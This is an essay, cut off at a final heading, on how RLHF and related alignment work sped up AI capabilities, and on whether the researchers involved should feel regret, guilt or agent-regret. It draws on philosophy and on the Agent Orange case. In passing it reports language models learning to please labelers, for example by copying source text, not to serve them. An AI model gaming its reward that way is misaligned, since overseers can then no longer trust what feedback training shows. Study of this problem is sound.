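# Should alignment researchers regret their work? Responsibility, counterfactual impact and changing course

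## How work on AI safety also advanced AI capabilities

Alignment research is meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, especially as the systems become more capable. Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems able to do more. Many people took up alignment research because they feared that a machine more capable than any human, pursuing the wrong goals, could kill everyone or take control from them. But several of the best-known alignment projects of the past decade were also capabilities research. They helped turn language models, which are programs that learn to predict text, into ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Those products attracted a great deal of investment in building more powerful systems. Some of the people who did this work now ask whether they should regret it.

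The dispute centres on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns their preferences, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) traces how this and related work moved through OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Ngo worked on safety at DeepMind from 2018 to 2020 and joined OpenAI in 2021, so he saw much of it himself. He also accuses many colleagues of finding safety reasons for things they already wanted to do, but he does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world.

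### How RLHF works, and why it sells

After its initial training, a language model continues text as a web page might, so a user who types a question may get an answer or just more questions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) call predicting the next word on the internet a misaligned objective, because it differs from following a person's instructions helpfully and safely. The work was a project of OpenAI's Alignment team. They further trained GPT-3, the company's 2020 large language model, in three steps.

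The team hired about 40 contractors. In the first step, the contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. In the second, the contractors ranked several model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a separate "reward model" to predict which answer a person would prefer. In the third, the language model generated answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. Because the reward model does the scoring, nobody has to read the answers in the third step, so a limited amount of human judgement can guide a long run of training.

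The team named the resulting models InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the largest version's answers to those of plain GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time. On tasks where answers should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, but showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

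Little of this was new ability. As Ouyang and colleagues point out, GPT-3 could already answer questions about computer code, but users had to word the prompt carefully. The further training even made the model worse on some standard tests of reading and translation, a loss they call an "alignment tax", and they recovered most of it by mixing some of the original training back in. The further training mainly made it easier for ordinary customers to get the model to do something useful. That helps capabilities research indirectly, because paying customers and interested investors allow the company to buy more computing power for the next model.

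Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, argued in a comment on Ngo's essay that progress on alignment will more or less inevitably speed up the sale of AI systems, because many of their most visible faults as products are alignment faults. He added that developers still compete mainly on how intelligent their models are, and that alignment is secondary.

### From simulated robots to GPT-3

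The method began a long way from chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and to move simulated robots. Reinforcement learning normally needs a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour, and for many tasks nobody can write a good one. (Their example is scrambling an egg.) So they showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network learned a reward from the answers by assuming that

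P(a person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the network assigns to the two clips. A gap in predicted reward thus works like a gap in chess ratings, where the larger the difference, the surer the outcome. The agent trained against this learned reward while people went on comparing clips. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

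"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" gave two reasons for the work on its first page. The first was that learning goals from people would make reinforcement learning, and machine learning generally, more widely applicable. The second was concern about a mismatch between human values and the objectives of AI systems, for which it cited Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, two prominent writers on the danger. Readers in 2017 could therefore see that the researchers expected the method to be useful as well as safe. The researchers also connect all three companies in this history. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei were at OpenAI, while Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg were at DeepMind. Amodei and another co-author, Tom Brown, later went to Anthropic.

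Christiano, Leike and Geoffrey Irving, who soon joined the effort at OpenAI, meant RLHF to be a first step. According to Ngo, each had a proposal for the next step, scalable oversight, which means finding ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. Irving proposed having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Ngo complains that the engineering went ahead but the next step more or less never came.

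Language was the obvious place to take the method, because people state most of what they care about in words. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied it to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.) They called reward learning for language a key to making reinforcement learning "practical and safe for real-world tasks", which is again both reasons in one phrase. Their main technical addition was a leash. The model trained on the adjusted reward

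R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)],

where r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, ρ is the original model, and β sets how heavily to punish the new model for drifting away from the old one. Without the penalty the model can slide into gibberish that happens to score well.

After training on only 5,000 human comparisons, the tuned model wrote continuations of a passage that people preferred to the original model's 86 percent of the time. Summaries went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, Ziegler and colleagues had what they described as "smart copiers", models that lifted whole sentences from the source. They suspected that some labelers were looking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy, and that the models had learned to copy as a result. The experiment showed a weakness in human supervision, but it also made the method work on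 language, and the team released code that let others use it.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was making its language models much larger. The first GPT was mainly the project of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever. Amodei, who ran the company's safety team, then pushed to scale up to GPT-2 and later GPT-3, and Ngo reports that Amodei justified this largely as a way to help alignment research. Ngo quotes two books in which participants explain their reasoning. In *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao reports that Amodei told her in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough to hold a meaningful conversation about human values and to take feedback from people. He also told her that nobody knew what human-level AI would look like, so OpenAI looked for systems that posed some of the same difficulties, as practice for "the bigger leagues". In *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby quotes Irving on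 the struggle to get language models to obey instructions, and on the conclusion that the team should just make the models stronger.

Amodei led the GPT-3 effort, which used 10,000 specialised processors. Safety research was one reason, but as Ngo understands it, Amodei also wanted to widen the company's lead over China.

Mallaby says that Christiano, Amodei and Irving favoured the aggressive scaling of GPT-2, which in his telling started the race. But Christiano has told Ngo that he did not support it, and Ngo understands that he opposed it inside the company. In Ngo's account, no public document from the time settles the matter. Christiano later co-authored work applying RLHF to GPT-2, but that does not show that he wanted the larger model built.

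The other correction concerns the 2020 scaling-laws paper, in which Amodei's team at OpenAI showed that language models improve predictably as developers add data, computing power and parameters. The paper did much to persuade academic researchers that very capable AI might be near. Ngo first cited it as an example of Amodei being unwilling to hold back even a result that directly accelerated capabilities. Commenters objected that OpenAI had delayed publication for about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing the paper at all. Ngo replied that he had no inside information and had inferred the claim because Amodei led the team and was the senior author. He withdrew it, but said he suspected the source was being too charitable. The evidence about Amodei's wishes is therefore only hearsay and inference, while the six-month delay is better supported.

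### WebGPT, InstructGPT and ChatGPT

By 2021 John Schulman was working on WebGPT, a GPT model that could browse the internet to answer questions. He had been at OpenAI from the beginning and had invented the reinforcement-learning algorithm that InstructGPT would use. Ngo remembers him giving an alignment reason for WebGPT, roughly that models able to look things up would be more honest. That reason drew in several researchers whose main concern was alignment, including Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders. But a commenter on Ngo's essay, who was on OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team at the time, recalls arguing with everyone involved that this was obviously a poor account of how the work would help.

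InstructGPT followed in early 2022. Schulman, Hilton and Wu were among its authors, as were Christiano and Leike. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which Ngo says grew faster than any earlier product and was one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI. A researcher who had been on the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". The question-and-answer format and the RLHF training were already in place, and the team had dropped the unreliable browsing. Ngo believes that ChatGPT also reused much of WebGPT's code. The evidence for this link is one unnamed colleague's account and Ngo's own memory, though the overlap in authors fits it. Ngo does not remember what safety case the team made for the launch, if it made one, but he guesses that they expected someone else to do it if they did not.

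How much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success is disputed. Ngo cites OpenAI's finding that labelers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. That comparison measures the combined effect of all three training steps, including the first, supervised fine-tuning on written demonstrations. Ngo says the larger model had already been fine-tuned this way, which would mean that the whole gap came from the later steps, with their human comparisons. But Ouyang and colleagues say the two models share an architecture and differ only in that InstructGPT was trained on human data. The confusion may have arisen because a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model does appear in their chart, as the baseline for scoring the others.

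Ngo also reports that the researcher Beth Barnes thinks the result is probably inflated because the model was trained to please labelers. In a preliminary experiment, Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. That rules out the possibility that the model was fitted to the quirks of particular labelers, but it may still have learned what labelers in general like to see.

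### DeepMind and Anthropic

DeepMind came to language models late. Its leaders were scientists with strong views about how to reach human-level AI, and they expected to get there through agents acting in simulated worlds. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, thought language had limited value because a model trained only on text has no contact with the things words refer to. Ngo recalls that around 2018 and 2019, the only people at DeepMind working on language used imitation and RLHF to teach virtual characters in game-like environments to follow instructions. He briefly did this work himself, on the safety team.

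Irving changed this when he moved from OpenAI to DeepMind. In a passage that Ngo quotes, Mallaby writes that Irving knew OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He could not say so openly, but he told his new colleagues that they needed to improve. He also rewrote for them his internal OpenAI paper "Language Is Enough", in which he argued that text already contains what people have learned from the world. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Others took over the scaling, and Irving led the development of Sparrow, a dialogue model trained with RLHF. The title of the Sparrow paper was about improving the alignment of dialogue agents. Hassabis later said that he had expected this work to fail because it seemed too easy, and that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Ngo considers the work important for Gemini, the family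 of models that Google sells today.

Ngo remembers people at DeepMind making two safety arguments. One was that good safety research needed larger models to study, the same reason Amodei had given at OpenAI. The other was that language models offered a safer path to human-level AI than agents trained purely by reinforcement learning, so speeding up language models was itself a gain. Irving has since written, in a post about joining the British government's AI security institute, that technical safety work inside companies both improves safety and speeds up AI progress. He had hoped the safety benefit would outweigh the acceleration and still thinks the arguments for that are often correct, but he found them uncomfortable to live with day to day.

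Anthropic began in 2021, when Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI. Its first paper on alignment, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), was a step towards a general-purpose text assistant that would be "helpful, honest, and harmless". The InstructGPT team soon borrowed these terms, using "helpful" for a model that helps users solve their task, "honest" for one that does not fabricate or mislead, and "harmless" for one that does no physical, psychological or social damage. Askell, Bai and colleagues tried simple measures, such as a well-chosen prompt, and found that the benefits grew with model size and that large models performed no worse as a result. They also found that training on ranked preferences, the kind of data behind RLHF, worked much better than training on imitation and often improved more with model size.

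Anthropic's researchers gave their reason for building an assistant in a passage that Ngo quotes. They said alignment researchers had been excused for working only on narrow systems or theory while there was no general and highly capable AI to study, but no longer had that excuse now that large language models existed. Ngo finds this close to absurd. As he sees it, Anthropic was building an assistant in order to have one to make safe, rather than making an existing one safer. The paper's abstract supports his description, since it refers to working towards such an assistant. Whether the description amounts to a criticism depends on how much researchers could have learned without building one, and safety researchers at all three companies generally thought they could have learned little.

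A second paper applied RLHF to the assistant, and a third replaced much of the human feedback with feedback from an AI system, guided by written principles. Claude came out of this work. Anthropic had a usable version before ChatGPT appeared but held it back, which Amodei has said was to avoid speeding up a race. Ngo counts the decision in the company's favour. Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023, when the race was well under way.

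### Money, recruits and reassurance

People worried about AI also helped AI companies raise money. Hassabis and Legg, who founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, met the investor Peter Thiel through that year's Singularity Summit. An institute co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known early writer on AI risk, organised the summit. The institute was set up in 2000 to speed up the development of AI but had since turned to its risks. Thiel's fund became one of DeepMind's first backers, as did Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was also funding research on threats to human survival. In 2021, Tallinn led Anthropic's first round of investment, worth $124 million.

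OpenAI started in December 2015 with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Both had warned publicly that advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had made AI risk one of its priorities, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and the foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation said it expected the partnership, and the influence it would bring, to do more good than the money.

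Warnings about AI also drew people into the field. Legg was an early member of LessWrong, the forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, and Ngo notes that Legg gave talks on the danger before founding DeepMind. Altman tweeted in February 2023 that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up human-level AI. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind find funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had a motive to tease one of his sharpest critics, and a tweet is weak evidence that Yudkowsky had more influence than anyone else, but Altman was describing his own decision when he wrote about starting OpenAI. People also had other reasons to join the field. Ngo admits that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

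Companies could also use their safety teams to reassure outsiders, whatever the teams' research had achieved. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who started there in 2018, describes in a comment how the company prepared researchers for questions about existential risk. Researchers were told to call such talk science-fiction alarmism, say that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design because a team of experts was working on it, and then turn to health and climate. By this account, resistance to discussing the risk came from the middle layers of the organisation rather than the top, and it took months of internal argument to loosen the rule. This is one person's memory of one company, but that person's job required knowing what researchers were supposed to say.

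In 2026 alignment researchers face the same kind of choice with more capable systems. Ngo reports that Anthropic has spent the past year pushing to automate alignment research, and he expects models that do this research well to be good at capabilities research too. Marks replied that he would have made the same choices in Christiano's place, and that he would change what he works on if those choices turned out to have made things worse.

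## Regret, agent-regret, guilt and remorse

The word "regret" covers several attitudes, and only some of them imply that anyone did wrong. Marks, for example, can stand by Christiano's choices and still be sorry about their results. Researchers who ask whether to regret their work may be asking about the result, their own part in it, or whether they were at fault.

### What each attitude implies about fault

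Regret about an outcome is the wish that it had been otherwise. Anyone can feel it about anything, and it implies no fault. A schoolteacher who has never worked in computing can regret that companies are racing to build more powerful AI. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace (2016) describes a stronger kind, all-in regret, in *Précis of The View from Here*, a summary of his book on how people look back. A person with all-in regret prefers, on balance, that the thing had not happened, and would undo it given the chance. Its opposite is affirmation, the preference that the thing should have happened as it did, and nobody can feel both about the same event at the same time. Wallace also allows a looser kind of regret, in which a person is pained by the bad side of something without wanting to undo it. A woman may be glad that she emigrated and pained that she missed her father's last years.

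Agent-regret is what a person feels about an outcome because they brought it about. It does not imply fault, though a person at fault can feel it too. The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term in his essay "Moral Luck", first published in 1976, and said that people can feel agent-regret only towards their own past actions. *Agent-Regret, Finitude, and the Irrevocability of the Past* (2024) starts from the sentence in which he called it "a particularly important species of regret".

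Guilt is the feeling that one has done wrong. It implies fault, so a blameless person who feels guilty is making a mistake, even if it is a natural one. Writers use "remorse" in different ways, but its most useful sense is pain at having wronged someone, together with a wish to make amends. Remorse also implies fault, but the attention is on the person wronged. A man who feels guilty about cheating his sister out of money may mainly want to stop feeling like a cheat, and confessing to a friend may be enough. If he feels remorse, he is thinking about his sister, and he will not feel much better until he has paid her back.

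People can also judge, with or without any feeling, that they chose wrongly. This judgment may be a moral criticism of the decision or only a criticism of the reasoning behind it. McQueen (2017), in *When Should we Regret?*, argues that people should not regret a decision that was justified when they made it. On that view, if Christiano and his colleagues had good enough reasons to develop RLHF in 2017, they should not regret that decision however the race turns out, though they could still regret the race itself.

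### The lorry driver

Williams illustrates agent-regret with a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, adds that the child suddenly darts out and that the driver is sober, attentive and keeping to a safe speed.

Suppose a passenger is sitting beside the driver in the cab. The passenger sees everything the driver sees and may be just as horrified, and both wish the child had lived. But only the driver can think "I killed a child". He may want to speak to the parents, or do something for them, in a way that would be odd for the passenger.

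Williams says that people will rightly try to comfort the driver by telling him that it was not his fault, which moves him towards the passenger's position. But they would have doubts about him if he got there too easily. He might fill in the accident report, truthfully remark that his brakes were in order and ask when he can have the lorry back, without seeming to care that it was his lorry that killed the child. For Williams, a person's life as an agent includes what he did as well as what he meant to do, so a driver who counted only his intentions as his own would be treating the death as something that had merely happened near him.

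A sceptic could explain people's doubts more simply. Bystanders rarely know that a driver was careful, and a careful person would usually go over the accident many times, looking for something he could have done. A driver who clears himself within a minute looks like someone who does not check. On this account, his distress is useful only as a sign of carefulness, and would have no point if everyone knew he had been careful. But Sussman takes Williams to mean that people would expect something like self-reproach even from a driver who was clearly not at fault. This is only weak evidence against the sceptic, since people may be judging him out of a habit formed in ordinary cases, where they cannot be sure.

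The driver's feeling is puzzling because self-reproach normally includes the thought that one did wrong, and he knows that he did not. He may even want the parents to forgive him when, as Sussman points out, there is nothing to forgive. He has no better word for what he wants from them. Perhaps the best that can be said for him is that by going to them, he acknowledges that they lost their child through something he did.

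AI research resembles the driver's case only loosely. The lorry certainly killed the child, but nobody yet knows how much harm faster progress in AI will do, and many people made their own choices between the first papers on human feedback and the race that followed. For now, a researcher's agent-regret can mostly be about having added to a danger. That is less serious than killing a child, but people do regret it. A man who had left a gate open beside a railway line, even for a good reason, would want to run back whether or not a child had gone through. The doubts about the untroubled driver also apply to researchers. If a researcher hears that his method helped to start a race and answers at once that someone else would have invented it, he may be right, but his colleagues could still wonder how much the danger had ever mattered to him.

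### Whether regret only adds misery

Not everyone thinks that the driver's distress does him credit. The philosopher Rüdiger Bittner asked whether such feelings are reasonable, and answered that they are not. Bittner (1992), in *Is It Reasonable to Regret Things One Did?*, is the usual reference for this view. Briley (2019), in *The Normative Justifications of Regret*, sums up the complaint: regret adds another pain to the first. The thought goes back at least to Spinoza, who held in the seventeenth century that someone who repents of an action is twice wretched. As a reconstruction, the argument needs four premises:

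1. Regret is painful.
2. The harm has already happened, and the pain cannot undo it.
3. A person can do everything useful afterwards without the pain, including learning from the mistake, compensating the people hurt and acting better next time.
4. It is unreasonable to keep up a pain that achieves nothing one could not achieve without it.

Regretting what one did is therefore unreasonable. This argument is better than it may look, because the driver's sleepless nights do nothing for the parents. A researcher could conclude that RLHF had done harm, move to other work and feel no worse than someone who has taken a wrong turning. Marks says he would change what he works on if the earlier choices had made things worse, and he could do that without feeling any pain.

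The premise most open to doubt is that people can do everything useful without the pain. Philosophy Talk's *The Logic of Regret* uses the example of someone who forgets a good friend's birthday. He cannot change that, but he can send a present, and he wants his friend to know that he would remember if he could do it over. If he sent the present but plainly did not mind having forgotten, she would still have reason to be hurt. Similarly, in the driver's case, an insurance company can and should pay the parents, but it cannot acknowledge to them what the driver did. Making amends sometimes means, in part, showing the injured person that the harm matters to the person who caused it, which is hard to do honestly if it does not.

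Wallace's reply is more fundamental because it does not depend on regret being useful. In *Replies*, Wallace argues that valuing something partly consists in being disposed to feel anxious when it is threatened, satisfied when it does well and distressed when it is damaged or destroyed. If so, a person cannot care about children's lives exactly as before while arranging to feel nothing when he kills a child. The fourth premise treats the pain as something a person accepts for the sake of a benefit. But grief is part of having loved someone, and it is reasonable because that person is dead, not because grieving brings benefits.

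Even so, Bittner is right about much actual regret. Neither reply establishes how much pain a person should feel or for how long, and a researcher who spends years in self-reproach, too demoralised to work, helps nobody. Whether regret moves people to repair harm is also partly a question for psychology, and some people surely put things right from duty alone. The replies do show that some pain at a harm one has caused can be reasonable, and that a person who felt none would have lost something of value.

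### When attachment gets in the way

People sometimes say they cannot regret a decision because of the good that came of it, and Wallace takes this claim seriously. One of his main examples is a girl who decides to have a child when she is much too young. Later she loves the child and cannot wish she had waited, because then this child would never have existed.

His argument starts from people's present attachments to those they love and to the projects that give their lives meaning. Being attached to someone involves, among other things, preferring that the person should have existed. Anyone who prefers that is committed to preferring whatever was necessary for it, much as someone who intends an end is committed to the means. Nobody can prefer, on balance, both that an event happened and that it did not. The mother therefore cannot have all-in regret about conceiving when she did.

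Wallace thinks the mother's decision was wrong when she made it, and that her love for the child does not change that. In *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here*, Wallace (2016) insists that being unable to regret an act does not justify it afterwards. Here he disagrees with Williams, as he interprets him. The mother can also wish that she could have had the same child when she was older, and she can be pained by the bad consequences of her decision.

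Consider a researcher who joined an AI company in 2019 to work on human feedback. She met her husband there, and they have a daughter. Her closest friends are colleagues, her reputation rests on the papers she wrote there, and her shares in the company paid for the house. She now suspects that the work did harm.

The researcher's daughter is the strongest obstacle to regret, since the girl would not exist if her mother had turned down the job. But almost any change before the conception might have meant a different child, so the mother's love for her is no more a reason to affirm the research than to affirm that year's weather. Wallace accepts such consequences. In his view, if someone's distant ancestors met while fleeing a famine, those who love that person face pressure to affirm the famine too. He calls this result a modest form of nihilism, though it does not justify the famine. The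 researcher can also regret anything she did after her daughter's birth without this difficulty.

She knows her friends because of the job, but they would have existed without it. Her career raises a different problem. The philosopher Niko Kolodny objected to Wallace that a person's life could exist without the projects that make it worth affirming, whereas the child could not have existed without the conception. Wallace grants that the commitment is looser in this case. He describes it as a pressure towards coherence, because a person's attitudes fit together badly if she affirms her life but regrets the projects that let her affirm it. The researcher may feel that pressure, but she can relieve it by admitting that she would probably have been just as happy working on something else. Her income matters to her mainly for what it bought. Wallace calls it the "bourgeois predicament" when people's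 attachment to expensive activities commits them to affirming the troubling social conditions that made those activities possible. She can put up with that predicament or give some of the money away.

If her work made AI more dangerous, then unlike the young mother, she put her daughter in danger along with everyone else. Her love for the girl makes it hard to wish that she had never joined the company, but it also gives her reason to wish that the race had never begun.

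A researcher might offer a limited defence of her work. Wallace notes that a man can be glad he took an umbrella, given that it rained, without having any view on whether it should have rained. Similarly, she can be glad she worked on human feedback, given that companies were going to build large language models, and leave open whether they should have built them. This attitude is coherent, and many people in the field may hold it. But she can treat the models as a given only if they were coming anyway, and not if her own team helped to bring them about.

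Wallace's critics think he makes the past too hard to regret. Véronique Munoz-Dardé gives the example of the mosque at Córdoba, whose visitors may both celebrate the building and recoil from the history behind it, and she thinks people can be ambivalent about much else in the same way. Wallace agrees about buildings. He even admits he has no argument that it would be incoherent to love a person while wishing that the conditions for that person's existence had never existed. He just finds it humanly unrealistic. So at most, the researcher will find all-in regret hard. That difficulty wouldn't make it wrong for her to feel it, and it is no evidence that her work did good.

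### What a person may owe without fault

The philosopher David Enoch (2012) offers an explanation of how the driver could owe the parents something even if he did nothing wrong. In *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, he separates being responsible for something from taking responsibility for it. He argues that there is room for a power to make oneself responsible, by an act of will, for something one was not responsible for before. His examples are the actions of one's child or one's country, and the unintended and unforeseen consequences of one's own actions. Promising is a familiar power of this general kind, since a man with no obligation to help his neighbour move house acquires one by promising to help.

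Enoch also argues that people may sometimes have a moral duty to take responsibility in this way. The driver is not responsible for the death, but he may have a duty to take responsibility for it. If so, he does something wrong by shrugging it off, even though he did nothing wrong before the accident. This identifies his failing more precisely than a description of his feelings does.

"Taking responsibility" can mean several things, and people who refuse to do it may be objecting to only one of them. In *Moral Entanglement*, Goetze distinguishes accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling them. When a child breaks a neighbour's window, the parents may not be at fault, but they still have to get it repaired. Likewise, a researcher can take on obligations arising from the work without accepting fault.

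One of these obligations is acknowledgement, which means saying plainly what one did and what seems to have come of it. A researcher might say "I worked on the method that made ChatGPT usable, and I think it sped things up" rather than "Mistakes were made across the industry." Candour goes further, and means sharing what one knows even when it is unflattering or spoils a good story. It matters especially in the history of RLHF, because much of the evidence about who wanted what is in the memories of those who were there. Ngo was being candid when he said that money and prestige had helped draw him to OpenAI, and again when he withdrew his claim about the scaling-laws paper. Repair means working to reduce the harm. The driver can go to one family, but a researcher who has added to a danger facing everyone has nobody in particular to go to, so repair will usually mean reducing the danger.

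It is hard to say how far this responsibility extends. *Pitfalls of Being in the World* (2023) notes that the philosophers Susan Wolf and Joseph Raz discuss only what people do inadvertently, while Enoch's account is very broad. A broad account suits AI research, because researchers publish their papers deliberately. But it could also cover the contractors who ranked answers for OpenAI, the engineers who made the chips and perhaps everyone who paid for a subscription. Two considerations help to narrow it. People owe more when more of the result came through their own work, and more when they are unusually able to help. Both apply to the inventor of a training method far more than to a contractor who ranked a few hundred answers.

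### Arthur Galston and Agent Orange

The American botanist Arthur Galston spent decades on this kind of repair. In 1943 he was a doctoral student at the University of Illinois, looking for a way to make soybeans flower before the autumn frosts. A synthetic compound called TIBA worked, but high doses made the leaves fall off. According to The World's *Chemical Bio-ethics* (2013), he cautioned readers about this when he published. He did not think of military uses for the discovery. He joined the navy and then moved on to other research, mainly on how plants respond to light.

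In the 1950s the American army wanted to strip the jungle that gave its enemies cover. Chou, in *Arthur William Galston (1920–2008)*, reports that two senior scientists from Fort Detrick, the army's centre for chemical and biological warfare, told Galston that his dissertation had led them to investigate two other compounds that act on plant hormones. Those compounds became the active ingredients of Agent Orange. From 1962 to 1971 American forces released about 19 million gallons of herbicide over Vietnam, more than half of it Agent Orange. Peterson (2004), in *Arthur W. Galston*, explains that Galston's own chemical was only a model for the product. He did not invent Agent Orange, and several other people made the decisions that led from his soybean research to the spraying of mangrove swamps.

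Galston could therefore have said that it had nothing to do with him. Dixon's *Spectator* column *Refoliation* calls that the conventional response for a scientist in his position. Instead, Galston told a conference that he had "felt moved to pursue further the implications of what I had done." In 1966, for a meeting of plant physiologists, he drafted a resolution warning of the danger to people, animals and the land. It went to President Johnson as a petition, which failed. Galston and his colleagues kept pressing for studies of the herbicide's toxicity. Laboratory tests then linked it to birth defects in rodents and traced the problem to dioxin, a contaminant from manufacturing. Galston and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson took the findings to President Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, whom Galston knew from his years at the California Institute of Technology. Nixon ordered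 an end to the programme in 1970, and according to Chou, the spraying of Agent Orange stopped in 1971.

Galston travelled to Vietnam during the war to see the damage, and he backed a plan for a botanical research institute in the north to help make the land productive again. People were still using one of the two ingredients at home, and in a letter to *Weeds Trees and Turf*, an American trade magazine, he called for severe limits on its use, or even a halt, until the chemical was certain to be harmless. He then taught bioethics at Yale for more than twenty years. He was candid about the limits of the evidence even when that was unwelcome. At 85, in a lecture attended by Lambeck, a reporter for the *Connecticut Post*, he sympathised with the Vietnamese who were suing the manufacturers but doubted that they could prove their case in court.

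He did all this without admitting any wrongdoing. "I feel this responsibility," he said at the lecture. But *Arthur Galston, Agent Orange Researcher, Is Dead at 88* (Pearce, 2008) quotes him as saying that any discovery is morally neutral and that its misuse is "not the fault of science." These remarks are consistent if Galston was taking responsibility, in Enoch's sense, for something that was not his fault.

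Galston is an easier example than most AI researchers for two reasons. He was already politically active, so some of his campaigning may have had little to do with agent-regret. In the interview *Arthur W. Galston* (2002), he recalls that DuBridge, then head of the California institute, warned him in the early 1950s that his politics would not help his career. He also had little to lose by attacking herbicides, since he had built his career on other work. He recognized this advantage in a letter defending one of his articles, where he wrote that people who had spent their whole professional lives on herbicides "will not lightly discredit a massive herbicide operation", and added that this made them human rather than dishonest. A researcher who still works at an AI company, on a successor to the method in question, is in the same position as those people.

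According to the *Economist*'s obituary, Galston once thought that a moral scientist should stay away from projects with bad applications, but he came to believe that the important thing was to stay involved, and to speak, write and testify so that others put the research to good use. Many safety researchers give a similar reason for working inside AI companies. But Galston stayed involved by criticizing the spraying from a university post, and he never helped the army make a better defoliant.

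### Three researchers

Suppose that three people each published a training method in 2020, that each method made more powerful AI arrive some months sooner, and that the earlier arrival caused harm.

Farah was unlucky. She had built a tool for finding false statements in a model's answers. Before publishing, she asked people who knew the industry whether it could also make models more capable, and they gave her good reasons to think not. Two years later, another group combined it with an unexpected discovery and made models more capable. Agent-regret fits her, as it fits the driver, but guilt and remorse do not, and she has no reason to think she chose wrongly. She should say openly what her tool made possible and, if she understands it better than anyone else, help to limit the damage. Her friends will tell her that it was not her fault, and in time she should believe them.

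Owen was careless. A colleague asked him whether his method would help companies build and sell stronger models. He said this was a question for the policy team, then forgot about it and released the code. Owen should judge that he chose wrongly, and guilt fits him, as does remorse towards the people he helped put in danger. He is guilty of failing to think, but he should not take the blame for the whole race, which others chose to run. Calling the episode bad luck, though, would leave out his own part in it. He owes what Farah owes and also an admission of fault, and he should change how he decides what to publish.

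Ingrid expected her method to bring forward powerful systems by a few months, and she decided that models that followed instructions would be worth it. She is like a health official who approves a vaccine knowing that a few people will react badly to it. If the official was right to approve it, she has no reason to feel guilty when a family writes to her about their son's reaction. She should still feel agent-regret, and she should answer the letter herself. Ingrid can likewise feel agent-regret about the harm without all-in regret about her decision. Guilt would fit only if her judgement was unreasonable given what she could have known, or if she had no right to take such a risk on behalf of people who had no say. Because she knew she was imposing a risk on them, she owes them a fuller account of her reasons than Farah does.

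Of the people in the history of RLHF, Irving comes closest to Ingrid's state of mind, because he is uneasy about safety work that also sped up AI. That unease can make sense even if he does not believe he chose wrongly.

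## Judging a decision by what could be known at the time

People who ask whether developing RLHF was a mistake may want to know whether Christiano and his colleagues chose reasonably, given what they knew or could have found out. This is an ex ante judgment. Or they may want to know whether the choice left the world worse off, which is an ex post judgment. Guilt depends on the ex ante judgment, because guilt implies fault, and people are not at fault for missing what nobody could have known.

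### A good bet that loses

Suppose a bag holds nine red balls and one black one, and Anna may draw a ball without looking. If it is red she wins £10, and if it is black she loses £30. On average she can expect to gain

0.9 × £10 − 0.1 × £30 = £6,

so she should play if she can afford the loss. She draws the black ball. The bet turned out badly, but she was right to take it, and she should take it again tomorrow if she gets the chance. Ben plays for the same stakes with a bag that he knows holds six red balls and four black ones. On average he can expect to lose £6. He draws a red ball and goes home £10 richer, but he still made a bad decision.

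Anna knows the odds in her game, but nobody in 2017 could look up the chance that a training method would help to start a race, so the argument has to be about what chance it was reasonable to believe in. People don't need to agree on an exact figure. Anna's game is worth playing as long as the chance of a black ball is below one in four, so two people who put it at 5 percent and 20 percent would both advise her to play.

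### Nagel's drivers and Williams's Gauguin

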